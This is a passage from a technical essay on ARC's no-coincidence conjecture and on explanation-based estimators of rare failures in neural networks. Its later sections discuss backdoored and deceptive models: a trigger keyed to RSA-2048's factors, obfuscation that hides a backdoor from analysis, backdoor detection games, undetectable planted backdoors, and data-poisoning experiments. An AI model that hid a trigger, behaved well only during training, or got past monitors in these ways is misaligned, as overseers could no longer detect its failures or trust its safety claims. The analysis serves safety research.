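The protocol works just as well for hit rates too low for any test to detect. At n = 100, an ordinary circuit's hit rate is about 10⁻³⁰, and a circuit with 16 times that rate would still take around 10²⁹ random runs to produce a single hit. But 100 questions are enough for the protocol, and the answers fit in 2,500 bytes.

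These answers depend on random questions, but an explanation is a fixed string. To turn the answers into an explanation, the checker needs a fixed list of questions that works for every circuit of a given size. The person answering cannot supply the list, because they could choose questions that happen to have answers. Good lists exist for every size, but a fast program must be able to produce them. This is possible if AM = NP, where *AM* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a fast checker can confirm by asking random questions. AM = NP follows from widely believed assumptions about how hard certain problems are for circuits.

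The protocol cannot certify safety because it shows that a set is large, whereas P requires the set of hits to be empty. Applying it to the inputs that are not hits does not help. At n = 20, a circuit with P has about 1.1 trillion of these, and an ordinary circuit has about a million fewer, a difference of about one part in a million. The protocol easily separates sets that differ by a factor of two, but the work grows as the sizes get closer. Here it would take on the order of 2ⁿ steps, which is no better than sampling.

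The same reasoning applies to a neural network and its catastrophe detector, provided that the detector runs in reasonable time and a program generates the inputs from random bits. The set to measure is then the set of random strings that lead to catastrophe. An estimator could start from its default and raise it whenever someone supplied enough correct answers. With the best answers available, the estimate would be at least about half the true rate, and no answers could raise it to much more than twice the true rate. If the conjecture is false, an estimator could still do this, but it might not be able to lower an estimate safely.

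But even when evidence exists, it may be infeasible to find. At n = 100, random search cannot feasibly find even one hit, and a hit with a particular label is harder to find. Someone who had planted a hidden trigger in a network might be able to answer the questions, but would have no reason to. ARC would probably not regard such answers as an explanation, because they show that failures are common without showing why. In practice, an estimate could therefore be too low or too high. A default that is too low always has a short correction, but nobody may be able to find it. If the conjecture is false, some defaults that are too high have no correction that the estimator could safely accept.

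### Relaxing the requirements

The argument rules out only estimators that meet all of its requirements, and relaxing any one of them lets some estimators back in.

The estimator must run in polynomial time. With more time, plain sampling is enough. By the rule of three, about 6.3 million runs without a hit at n = 20 put the 95% upper bound on the hit rate below the threshold, without any explanation. At a million runs per second, this takes about six seconds, but at n = 60 it takes about 220,000 years. Polynomial time is not the same as practical time, however. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is not polynomial, but at n = 100 it needs only 1,024 steps, while one that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10²⁰. So even if the conjecture is false, useful estimators that are slightly slower than polynomial could still exist.

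The explanation also has to be short. ARC's post suggests that explanations only slightly longer than the circuit are probably enough, which is a stronger claim than the conjecture makes. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC wants explanations no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, because it hopes to learn the explanation alongside the network. Even if the conjecture is true, this hope could fail if the shortest explanations were, say, as long as the cube of the network's size. With no limit on length, an explanation always exists, since one can list the circuit's output on every relevant input, but at n = 100 this list would have about 10⁶⁰ entries.

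A checker that can question a prover can verify more than one that only reads a fixed string. Christiano and colleagues point out that, in known interactive protocols, a fast checker can verify any statement that has an exponentially long proof. The statement that a circuit has property P is of this kind, so even if the conjecture is false, a sufficiently powerful prover could still convince a fast checker that a circuit is safe. Unlike Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol, these protocols may take many rounds. They also require the prover to do an exponential amount of computation, so they give no practical way to certify a network.

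Allowing critics to reply is another way out. Christiano and colleagues design their estimators to take a set of arguments, so that one person can correct another's. They require only that some argument keep the estimate close to the right value whatever other arguments accompany it, so a misleading argument may still succeed on its own. This requirement is weaker than (b), where the verifier V sees only the arguments that one person submits, and that person can leave out the one that matters. If critics can always add to the set, a simple estimator works. It returns 2⁻ⁿ if someone supplies a hit and 0 otherwise. Nobody can supply a hit for a circuit with P, but in principle a critic can always supply one for an ordinary circuit. Finding one by random search would take about a million tries at n = 20. At n = 100 it would be infeasible, and the estimator would return 0 for ordinary circuits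 too.

One could also drop the requirement that the estimator check explanations. An explanation could then contain the answer, and the estimator could repeat it. ARC's newer statements of its goal do not require this check, since ARC expects explanations to come from a trusted process that monitors training. Such an estimator can have (a) without (b), but it is only as reliable as the source of its explanations.

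The threshold argument needs errors smaller than about 2⁻ⁿ. ARC's matching sampling principle requires less precision on ordinary circuits, because it compares the estimator's error with that of sampling for the same computing time. With 10,000 runs at n = 20, the typical sampling error is about one in 100,000, which is ten times the default rate. An estimator that returned 0 for every ordinary circuit would have a much smaller error. Sampling needs about four million runs before its typical error shrinks to half the default rate. An estimator can therefore match sampling for any feasible computing time and still fail to distinguish a circuit that never has a hit from one that has a hit every million runs, so it would not help with the rare failures for which ARC wants estimators.

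Finally, a single estimator has to work for circuits of every size. If the conjecture is false, there might still be a good estimator for each size, but no general method for constructing them. ARC allows a different estimator for each network architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts before training sets the weights), but this helps less than it seems to. As ARC observes, an estimator for a universal Turing machine, a single program that can run any other, would give an estimator for every architecture. Similarly, an architecture flexible enough to imitate any reversible circuit can have weights that make it behave like circuits on which its estimator fails.

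Such weights are a tiny share of all possible weights, however, so an estimator that is not misled by explanations on 99% of networks with random weights might still fail on the imitations. Dunbar and Aaronson give conditions under which the threshold argument would apply to random networks directly. The conditions concern the network's *activation function*, the simple non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. If this function averages zero on normally distributed inputs, as the common function tanh does, they show that the outputs of a wide, deep random network on different inputs are almost independent. The rare property is again that no input in a given set makes every output negative. If the network has k outputs, each input has about a 2⁻ᵏ chance of making them all negative, so 2⁻ᵏ replaces 2⁻ⁿ as the default. With the popular activation function ReLU, outputs on different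 inputs become more alike as depth increases, so avoiding an all-negative output is not much of a coincidence. Refuting the conjecture for circuits would not automatically refute a version for networks, or vice versa.

An estimator could also satisfy (a) only for the networks that training produces. The verifier built from it would miss other circuits with property P, so it would not prove the conjecture. Such an estimator could therefore exist even if the conjecture is false.

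## Whether the failure would reach trained networks

If the no-coincidence conjecture is false, every fast verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits misses some circuits with property P. Whether an AI developer should worry about this depends on how the conjecture fails. There are four possibilities:

- *False in wording.* A detail of the formal statement breaks it, and a small repair would make it true.
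- *False out of reach.* Circuits with P but no explanation exist, but no feasible process would ever produce one.
- *False for typical circuits.* Most circuits with P have no explanation, at infinitely many sizes.
- *False for trained networks.* Ordinary training produces networks with rare behaviour that no short explanation can account for.

The last possibility concerns networks, while the conjecture concerns reversible circuits, so either a proof or a disproof of the conjecture would need a further argument to apply to it. Suppose that a circuit D combines a trained network with its catastrophe detector and outputs 1 for a catastrophe. The hardness proof described earlier turns D into a reversible circuit that has P exactly when D never outputs 1. That reversible circuit has a very unusual form, so a verifier could reject 99% of random circuits and still accept every circuit of that form,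 whatever D does, in which case its acceptance would explain nothing about the network.

### Circuits that a fast process can produce

A counting argument suggests that the missed circuits would be hard to produce, though this is an inference, not a claim by ARC. Suppose we write each circuit as compactly as possible in bits, and a verifier accepts a program as an explanation if it is at least ten bits shorter than the circuit and prints the circuit within a fixed polynomial time. There are too few such programs to cover even 1% of circuits, so the verifier rejects at least 99% of random ones. But it accepts every circuit that a fast enough process produces from noticeably less information than the circuit contains. If the conjecture is false, this verifier misses some circuits with P, and those circuits cannot have come from such a process.

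Some neural networks do come from such a process. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. ARC's current best guess is that certain kinds of compression are the right way to describe structure to an estimator.

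Developers can take little comfort from this argument, though. A language model's training data may contain more bits than its weights, in which case the data and the training program together are not a shorter description than the weights. The verifier also accepts compressible circuits whether or not they have P. Someone can know that AlphaZero's weights come from a short program without knowing how often it makes a particular blunder.

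### Would unexplained circuits be common?

Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is false, unexplainable circuits may be widespread, and that AI models therefore probably contain some. This requires two inferences, one from a false conjecture to typical circuits and another from typical circuits to trained networks.

The first step is sound as a statement about evidence. If typical circuits with P have no explanation, the conjecture is false, so learning that it is false should raise anyone's confidence that typical circuits have none. Someone who had put 50% on the conjecture being false and 5% on it being false for typical circuits should move the 5% to 10%. Any further increase depends on the disproof. A proof that every verifier misses most circuits with P at each size would support the claim about typical circuits much more than a proof that every verifier misses a few.

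The obscure circuits would have to be at least as common as circuits that have P for a simple reason. For example, in a random circuit generated by ARC's method with n = 20 and 400 layers, the 0 on any one of the last 20 input wires enters one gate in each layer. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 3,456 (about 8.6%) always pass this bit on to one of their three outputs, either unchanged or flipped, whatever the other two bits are. If that happens in every layer and the bit ends up as a 1 on one of the last 20 wires, no output can end in 20 zeros, so the circuit has P. The explanation is a list of the wires that carry the bit, which a verifier can check in one pass.

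More than one in 10^428 random circuits has P for this reason, whereas luck would produce P in only about one in 10^455,391. For most circuits with P to lack an explanation, obscure structure would have to produce P more often than this one simple pattern does. Nobody has shown whether it does.

To support the second step, someone would have to show that training tends to find obscure structure. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each in response to examples, rather than drawing weights at random and keeping those with a surprising property. Hilton argues that because training is incremental, automated and based on mathematical principles, it seems quite possible to find explanations in a similar way. This reason for hope is specific to trained networks, so a disproof for random circuits would not refute it.

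### Posing the question for neural networks

A no-coincidence conjecture for networks needs random networks for which its property would be surprising. Dunbar and Aaronson work out which random networks meet this condition. In their version, a network has the property if no input from a given set makes all of its outputs negative.

They give a network random weights, feed it two different inputs, and follow the correlation between the signals that the inputs produce at each layer. If the correlation at one layer is k, the correlation at the next is a function C(k), up to corrections that shrink as the network gets wider. C(k) is a power series in k whose coefficients are all at least zero and add up to 1. Its constant term is

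C(0) = (average of σ(z))² ÷ average of σ(z)²,

where σ is the activation function and z is a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve, also called a Gaussian).

If σ is non-linear and averages zero, then C(0) = 0, so uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated. Any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 shrinks towards 0, eventually by a roughly constant factor per layer. If σ has a nonzero average, uncorrelated signals become correlated, and the correlation never decays to 0.

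The common function ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1/√(2π), about 0.4, and the average of its square is 1/2, so C(0) = 1/π, or about 0.32. Two signals that start with a correlation of 0 have correlations of 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after the next four layers, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its average zero and prevents this rise. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over three layers and continues towards 0. The function tanh already has an average of zero.

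Almost every deep ReLU network with random weights therefore has the property. The exceptions are networks whose nearly identical outputs all happen to be negative. The question makes sense for networks that use tanh or shifted ReLU.

Even for random networks, the theorem holds only if width grows exponentially with depth. The remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only polynomially with width, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. The theorem covers only random weights, so it does not describe trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their version of the conjecture is true.

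As printed, their version is almost certainly false, but only because of its wording. It uses tanh networks with n outputs, where an input is n numbers, each +1 or −1. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input, and so would have the property by luck. No verifier could accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks. The property could be rare only if nearly every random network had exactly one such input, and there is no reason to expect that. In a talk describing the question, Aaronson gives the network 2n input bits, which raises the expected number to 2ⁿ and fixes the problem.

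The choice of 99% is less likely to be a flaw of this kind, because if the extra assumption in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* holds, the conjecture implies versions of itself with any stricter percentage.

### Evidence about explanations

The most direct test of typical circuits is the experiment Neyman reported, in which every small circuit drawn from those with P had it for an obvious reason. The result probably depends on the circuits being short. At n = 3, a random shuffle has P about once in 10,000 tries. A three-layer circuit has P because of a preserved bit about three times in 10,000, so structured circuits are easy to find. With the nine layers that ARC's recipe specifies, a preserved bit gives P only about once in eight billion, so nearly all circuits with P would have it by chance and have no structure to see.

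Larger circuits would not necessarily make a better test. From about n = 7, circuits with a preserved bit outnumber those that have P by chance, even at full depth, so random draws from the circuits with P would keep turning up easy cases. A better experiment would exclude every circuit with a known kind of structure and examine the rest.

ARC has proved a no-coincidence principle in one simpler setting, a random network of three groups of 10,000 points where each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability 1/100. Such a network typically contains about a million triangles, and one with well over ten million would be thousands of standard deviations above the average. Hilton reports that there is a fast verifier that accepts some short explanation for every network with that many triangles and almost never accepts one for a random network. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan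 Bhatt extended the result to other shapes. ARC concluded that the setting was not rich enough to make the principle interesting, and moved on to circuits.

Christiano's argument in *Returning to ARC* is broader. He imagines a simulation in which billiard balls favour one side of the table, and a search algorithm that works 99% of the time when he expected it to work 1% of the time. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their analysis to roughly agree with the experiment. He thinks neural networks differ from these systems only in being more complex.

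The record of explanations in mathematics and physics bears on trained networks more than on typical circuits, because it concerns phenomena that people have come across. But the record is selective, since mathematicians and physicists choose problems that look solvable and treat an unexplained result as unfinished work, not as a counterexample. The explanations were also written for human experts, who can adopt a new kind of argument when they need one, whereas a verifier is a fixed algorithm.

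ARC's own attempts to turn structure into better estimates have not yet added to that record. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

Aaronson's contrary guess is that a network with the unlikely property will by default have it for an inscrutable reason. But some networks with the property have it for simple reasons. For example, if the weights leading to one output are the exact negatives of the weights leading to another, the two outputs always have opposite signs, so they are never both negative. Random weights come close enough to this arrangement far more often than luck alone would produce the property. Aaronson's guess is therefore right only if obscure reasons are more common than this, and he gives no calculation to support it.

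### The matching sampling principle

ARC's current research rests on the matching sampling principle, and a false conjecture would not refute it directly. Let M be an architecture and θ its weights. The network takes two inputs, c and x, and returns a number, M_θ(c, x). The goal is to estimate its average over x for a given c. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states the principle roughly as follows. For every architecture there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, and for every ε > 0:

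- G runs in at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over random values of c and x, and Var_x is the variance as x changes. The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error of plain sampling with 1/ε² samples. With ε = 0.01, G has to do as well as 10,000 samples in about the same time.

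Without the variable c, called the context, π could contain the average output and G could copy it. With a 40-bit context there are about 1.1 trillion averages to estimate, usually far too many for π to list. G has to be accurate only on average over contexts, because a context could itself encode a program with its own hidden structure. Since π is fixed before c is chosen, it may not describe that structure.

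Unlike the no-coincidence conjecture, the principle does not limit how wrong a misleading explanation can make G's estimate. Suppose M_θ runs a reversible circuit and returns 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. If the circuit has P, the output is always 0, so the variance is 0 and the inequality requires G to return exactly 0. The one-word explanation "safe" would be enough if G returned 0 whenever it received that word and used the default otherwise. The inequality would also allow G to return 0 when someone attached the same word to a dangerous circuit.

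The only possible obstacle is the requirement that G be mechanistic, a term with no formal definition. But if the conjecture is false, ARC would have less reason to believe the principle. *Competing with sampling* considers a circuit with 100 input bits, a simple estimate of 0.5 and a true average of 0.49. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator to do as well as sampling because of the intuition behind the no-coincidence conjecture, that a difference too large to be due to chance must have a structural cause, which π can point out.

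### Explanations that nobody can check

The first of Neyman's two reasons for not requiring G to check its explanation applies to a version of the principle in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training. If that version holds, the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training, and checking each explanation would add nothing to the guarantee.

The second reason is that some facts about a network have no short proof. For example, a training algorithm could try many random settings of the weights and keep the one whose average output is, by chance, furthest from what its structure suggests. An algorithm that tracks the search can record that the chosen network is an extreme case but cannot give a short proof of this, so G has to accept the record without one.

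For example, suppose that each setting of the weights is 1,000 bits long and makes the network behave like a different random function, which returns 0 or 1 on each of a billion inputs. A typical network's average output is within about 0.00002 of 0.5. The most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks has an average about 37 standard deviations from 0.5, such as 0.5006. The no-coincidence principle does not imply that this average has an explanation, because one network that extreme is to be expected among so many.

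Sampling matches the accuracy of the structural estimate of 0.5 after about 720,000 runs and surpasses it with more. An estimator that checks 720,000 inputs and assumes that the rest split evenly has examined less than 0.1% of all inputs, so its estimate stays close to 0.5. It can match sampling if π specifies that the network is an outlier and by how much. Otherwise it needs roughly 1,000 times as long, enough to check most of the inputs. In general, explanations that G can check would require extra time proportional to the length of θ. Neyman does not expect this to be feasible in practice. For a network with a trillion weights, it would mean at least a trillion times as much computation.

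Neyman requires π to report only properties that result from how the network's weights were selected, not accidental quirks. But G cannot enforce this rule, so a developer who relies on the estimate has to trust the process that wrote π. Plain sampling does not require this trust, because it uses no account of where the network came from.

Developers could test part of that trust by comparing the estimates with samples for common behaviours and discarding an explaining algorithm that gets those wrong. For a catastrophe that occurs once in a trillion inputs, they would have no samples to compare, so they could not tell a false assertion that the network is safe from a true one. The accuracy guarantee would not settle the matter either, because it covers a particular training algorithm and its matching explaining algorithm. If someone tampers with the training run or the record of it, the guarantee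 no longer applies.

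## Deliberately hidden failures: no explanation, or one that cannot be found

Someone who plants a hidden trigger can choose the network on which an estimator does worst, and a capable model that conceals its aims may have much the same effect. An explanation-based estimator can miss the hidden failure because no short explanation of the network's behaviour exists, or because one exists but nobody can feasibly find it. The estimate can also be accurate and still useless, because the trigger practically never occurs in the distribution the testers chose. The no-coincidence conjecture concerns only the first of these problems, whether an explanation exists.

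### A trigger that testers cannot produce

Christiano's example of a useless but accurate estimate involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge in 2001. Nobody is known to have factored it. A model could behave well until its input contains the two factors, and then turn harmful. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but testers can't produce the right pair, even if they understand exactly how the model works. If somebody factors the number years later and publishes the result, every copy of the model that receives the factors as input could turn harmful.

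If testers put a random 1,024-bit prime in the relevant part of the input, the probability of hitting either factor is below 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁵, because there are more than 10³⁰⁵ such primes. A perfect estimator would return this tiny probability, and nobody would take it as a warning.

Choosing a better distribution would not help. If testers could draw from a distribution that produced the factors once in a million draws, they could factor RSA-2048 themselves by drawing a few million times and multiplying each candidate pair to check it. So as long as factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible, its factors have negligible probability under every distribution that testers can draw from. Randomising the uncertain details, as Hilton suggests for a newspaper from 2032, works only when there are few enough possibilities to cover.

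The Alignment Research Center's hope of catching deceptive models when they occasionally mistake a test for real use also fails for the RSA model, which doesn't have to judge whether it is in a test. No wrong pair of primes multiplies to the right number, so its catastrophe rate in testing could be lower than that of a harmless model that has rare accidents. Training the model to lower its estimate would be equally ineffective, since removing the trigger lowers the estimate by less than 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁵.

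The model's behaviour has a short explanation whether or not the conjecture is true. Anyone who found the check inside the network could alter the network's internal activity as if the check had succeeded and see what the model does next. This is a form of relaxed adversarial training, which replaces the search for a harmful input with an easier problem, but the method depends on finding the check.

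A model might also look for many signs that the news is real before acting on it. ARC gives an example of a detector that fires only when 20 features of the model's activity are present at once. If each feature is present on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability that the detector fires is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single event, such as a convincing announcement that RSA-2048 has fallen, sets off all 20, the true probability could be as high as one in 100. An explanation that includes the common cause would correct the estimate, if somebody found it.

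### What obfuscation hides

Cryptographers have studied how to make the workings of a program impossible to find. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* is a fast algorithm that rewrites a program, without changing what it does, in such a way that its original form is hidden. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no fast algorithm can tell noticeably better than by guessing which one was obfuscated. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to k one at a time, while another uses the formula k(k + 1)/2. The obfuscated code would not reveal which method the original used.

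ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the promise more strongly, as hiding everything about a program except its input-output behaviour. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The weaker promise is still powerful, because obfuscating a program hides as much as obfuscating the most tangled program of the same size and behaviour. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator, whose security rests on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard. ARC reports that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

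If a developer obfuscates a safe network that has a short explanation, the obfuscated network still has a short explanation, consisting of the original network, its explanation and the obfuscator's random choices. A verifier can check the new explanation in polynomial time by rerunning the obfuscator, confirming that it produces exactly the obfuscated network, and then checking the original explanation.

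Someone who has only the finished weights may have no feasible way to find this explanation, even if the original network just outputs 0 every time. Suppose a fast algorithm could take any obfuscated version of this trivial network and find a proof that it never outputs 1. Someone could then obfuscate any circuit and run the algorithm on the result. If the circuit never outputs 1, its obfuscated form looks just like that of a trivial network of the same size, so the algorithm would find a proof. If the circuit does output 1 on some input, no valid proof exists. The algorithm would therefore decide whether a given circuit ever outputs 1, which is an NP-complete problem. If such problems have no fast algorithms, even randomised ones, then no fast algorithm can find the proofs.

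This argument is about explanations that amount to proofs, while the conjecture allows a verifier that makes some mistakes. But the argument shows that a trivial explanation can exist and be infeasible to find. This would hold even if the conjecture were true. ARC accepts that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, standard analysis of them "would be hopeless in the worst case".

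ARC expects the same difficulty in finding out what a model knows. A harmful plan might depend on a scientific fact that the model has learned and people have not, for example that a chemical used to improve refrigerators also damages the ozone layer. ARC thinks that extracting every such fact from a finished model would be completely infeasible, so it proposes watching training as it happens.

### A game between attacker and defender

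Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can catch a hidden trigger. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. They define a game for a class F of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
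2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can test it on random inputs, but does not see the other function. The defender also gets the trigger, an advantage the testers of the RSA model lack. This corresponds to having a monitor that checks each input as it arrives in real use.

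Defence is possible because the trigger is random and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose every function in F returns 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could choose the function that returns 1 on the trigger, then backdoor it by switching to a function that returns 1 on some other input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would almost always see a function and an unrelated input on which it doesn't return 1, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

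With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of winning depends on ε and the *VC dimension* d of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". As n grows, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

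The defender does better when the backdoor changes fewer inputs. The defender learns a new function from random examples of the suspect one, uses it to predict the output on the given input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. This works if the examples include no inputs that the attacker changed, and a smaller ε lets the defender use more examples before a changed input is likely to turn up. The defender repeats the process with new examples and takes a majority vote. For example, if d is a million and ε is one in a billion, each round can use about 200 million examples. With enough rounds, the bound in the proof then gives the defender at least about a 98% chance of winning.

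The learning method behind this result takes exponential time. A class of functions is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, with high probability and to any desired accuracy. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class also has an efficient defence, provided ε is below some polynomially small threshold. The defender uses the fast learning algorithm in place of the slow one.

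Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and a backdoor may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The defender flags an input if it leads to a leaf at depth 20 or more. In an honest tree, a random input reaches such a leaf with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about one in 1,000. In a backdoored tree, the trigger nearly always reaches one, because if it reached shallow leaves in both the honest and backdoored trees, the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. The defender evaluates the tree once and needs no examples.

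This defence uses how the function computes its answer, as ARC's estimators are meant to do. It's unclear how far the approach extends. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a very simple one on a single input. Every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looked for unusual patterns at individual gates would find none. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the defender might have to rewrite such a formula first. They also leave open whether shallow circuits have an efficient defence.

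Christiano and colleagues prove that, for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no polynomial-time defender can be sure of winning noticeably more than half the time, even if the attacker changes the function's output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

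A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win the same game. The VC dimension is at most the number of bits needed to describe a function in the class. At n = 100, with circuits described in a million bits, dε is below 10⁻²⁴. The circuit contains everything the defender needs, but a fast algorithm can't extract it. Christiano and colleagues add that a defender who had the secret key from the construction could easily detect the trigger. The key would serve as a short explanation of the backdoor, so this failure, too, would occur even if the no-coincidence conjecture were true.

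They study backdoors as an analogy for models that learn to cooperate only during training. The analogy is imperfect, because such a model need not work for a randomly chosen trigger. Learning a replacement from examples is also an unsatisfying defence when a similar learning process produced the problem. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, but could much more plausibly produce networks that are obfuscated in an informal sense.

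### Backdoors in trained models

The game gives the defender a suspicious input, and a defender without one is worse off. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can backdoor any model so that nobody who can only query it can feasibly detect the change. For certain simple learning methods that use random features, they argue that the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. This argument assumes that two problems are hard to solve, Continuous LWE (a noisy-equations problem) and Planted Clique (finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network). Aaronson writes that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have pointed out technical issues with the paper, which he doesn't explain, and that further work is needed to clarify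 the situation.

Attackers who can only corrupt the training data are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers and reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those labels installs the rule, the training procedure is an algorithm that learns the rule from examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run it to recover the rule. So this kind of attack can't install a rule that no fast algorithm can learn.

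Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models learned the easier rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the harder rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50% on new inputs, the level expected from chance, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

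The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which nobody has for a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness used in training, or optimise the training inputs against the rule. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor is inserted by some means other than labels. The theorem also wouldn't cover a rule that a capable model worked out for itself, without training examples of the trigger.

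### What a false conjecture would add

In all of these cases, an estimator can miss a hidden failure even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true. If the conjecture were false, that would change what we can conclude from a missing explanation. This is easiest to see for reversible circuits, where the failure is a hit and safety means property P. A *certificate* is an explanation that the verifier accepts.

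If the conjecture is true, there is a verifier for which every circuit with property P has a certificate. A circuit without one must therefore have a hit somewhere, so proving that no certificate exists would prove the circuit unsafe. If the conjecture is false, every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits leaves some safe circuits without certificates. Even searching every possible explanation and finding no certificate would not reveal whether the circuit was safe or had a concealed failure.

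An analyst without enough computation to run the circuit on every input could ask a more capable but untrusted party, such as the company that trained the network or an advanced AI system, for a certificate that the circuit is safe. If the conjecture is true, a sufficiently capable party can always produce a certificate for a safe circuit, so failing to do so is incriminating. If the conjecture is false, the party can reply that the circuit is safe for no reason that anyone can write down. That could be true, but a party that was hiding something could say the same.

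If the other party says its network is safe but has no certificate, the strength of that excuse depends on how often safe networks lack certificates. Suppose networks with hidden failures never have certificates, and the other party would always supply one if it existed. If one safe network in 100 lacks a certificate, a missing certificate makes the odds of a hidden failure 100 times higher. If nine in ten safe networks lack one, the odds rise by only about 11%. The conjecture being false does not settle how common such networks are, because safe circuits without certificates could still be extremely rare.

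Even if the conjecture is true, a certificate would not prove that a circuit is safe, although a missing certificate would prove that it is dangerous. The verifier may wrongly accept some circuits, and if NP and coNP differ, it must wrongly accept infinitely many. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of them to the verifier would produce one that never errs, which is possible only if the two classes are equal. The 1% limit on errors applies to random circuits, but someone who wanted to hide a failure would look for a circuit that the verifier wrongly accepts.

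One could object that none of this matters in practice, because nobody can search all possible explanations, so an analyst who fails to find a certificate can't tell whether none exists or it is just too hard to find. In the obfuscated case, a safe network has a certificate that nobody can feasibly find, so failing to find one is already weak evidence of danger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a similar point about its matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*. ARC asks what use it is to know that an explanation exists if nobody can find it, and so proposes a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training.

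Christiano's own estimates support this objection. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, though he thinks it very likely that explanations exist. If "very likely" means 90%, then at most 10 of the 90 percentage points of failure come from explanations not existing. The rest come from other causes, mainly the difficulty of finding the explanations.

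Christiano hopes that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than discovering it. Mathematicians have reliably explained by hand the thousands of interesting phenomena they found by hand, so perhaps gradient descent can explain what it has found. This hope is weakest for deliberately hidden failures. Obfuscation takes polynomial time, but explaining the result from the finished code can be infeasible, and someone hiding a failure can choose an obfuscation method for this reason.

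The objection is strongest when the analyst has only the finished weights. It is weaker when someone else has the information that the analyst would have to search for, such as the random choices that an obfuscator made or a complete and honest record of training. That person could supply an explanation without an infeasible search, as long as one exists. If the conjecture fails for trained networks as well as for some rare circuits, a developer could keep a perfect record of training a safe network and still have no certificate that the network is safe.

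## Falling back to average-case estimation

A developer who cannot count on a certificate for every safe network could settle for an estimator that is accurate on average. Circuits with property P are so rare that an estimator can get all of them wrong and still have a tiny average error, so disproving the no-coincidence conjecture would not undermine an average-case guarantee. But the average can be over networks or over the inputs to a single network, and each leaves different failures uncovered.

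### Averages over random networks

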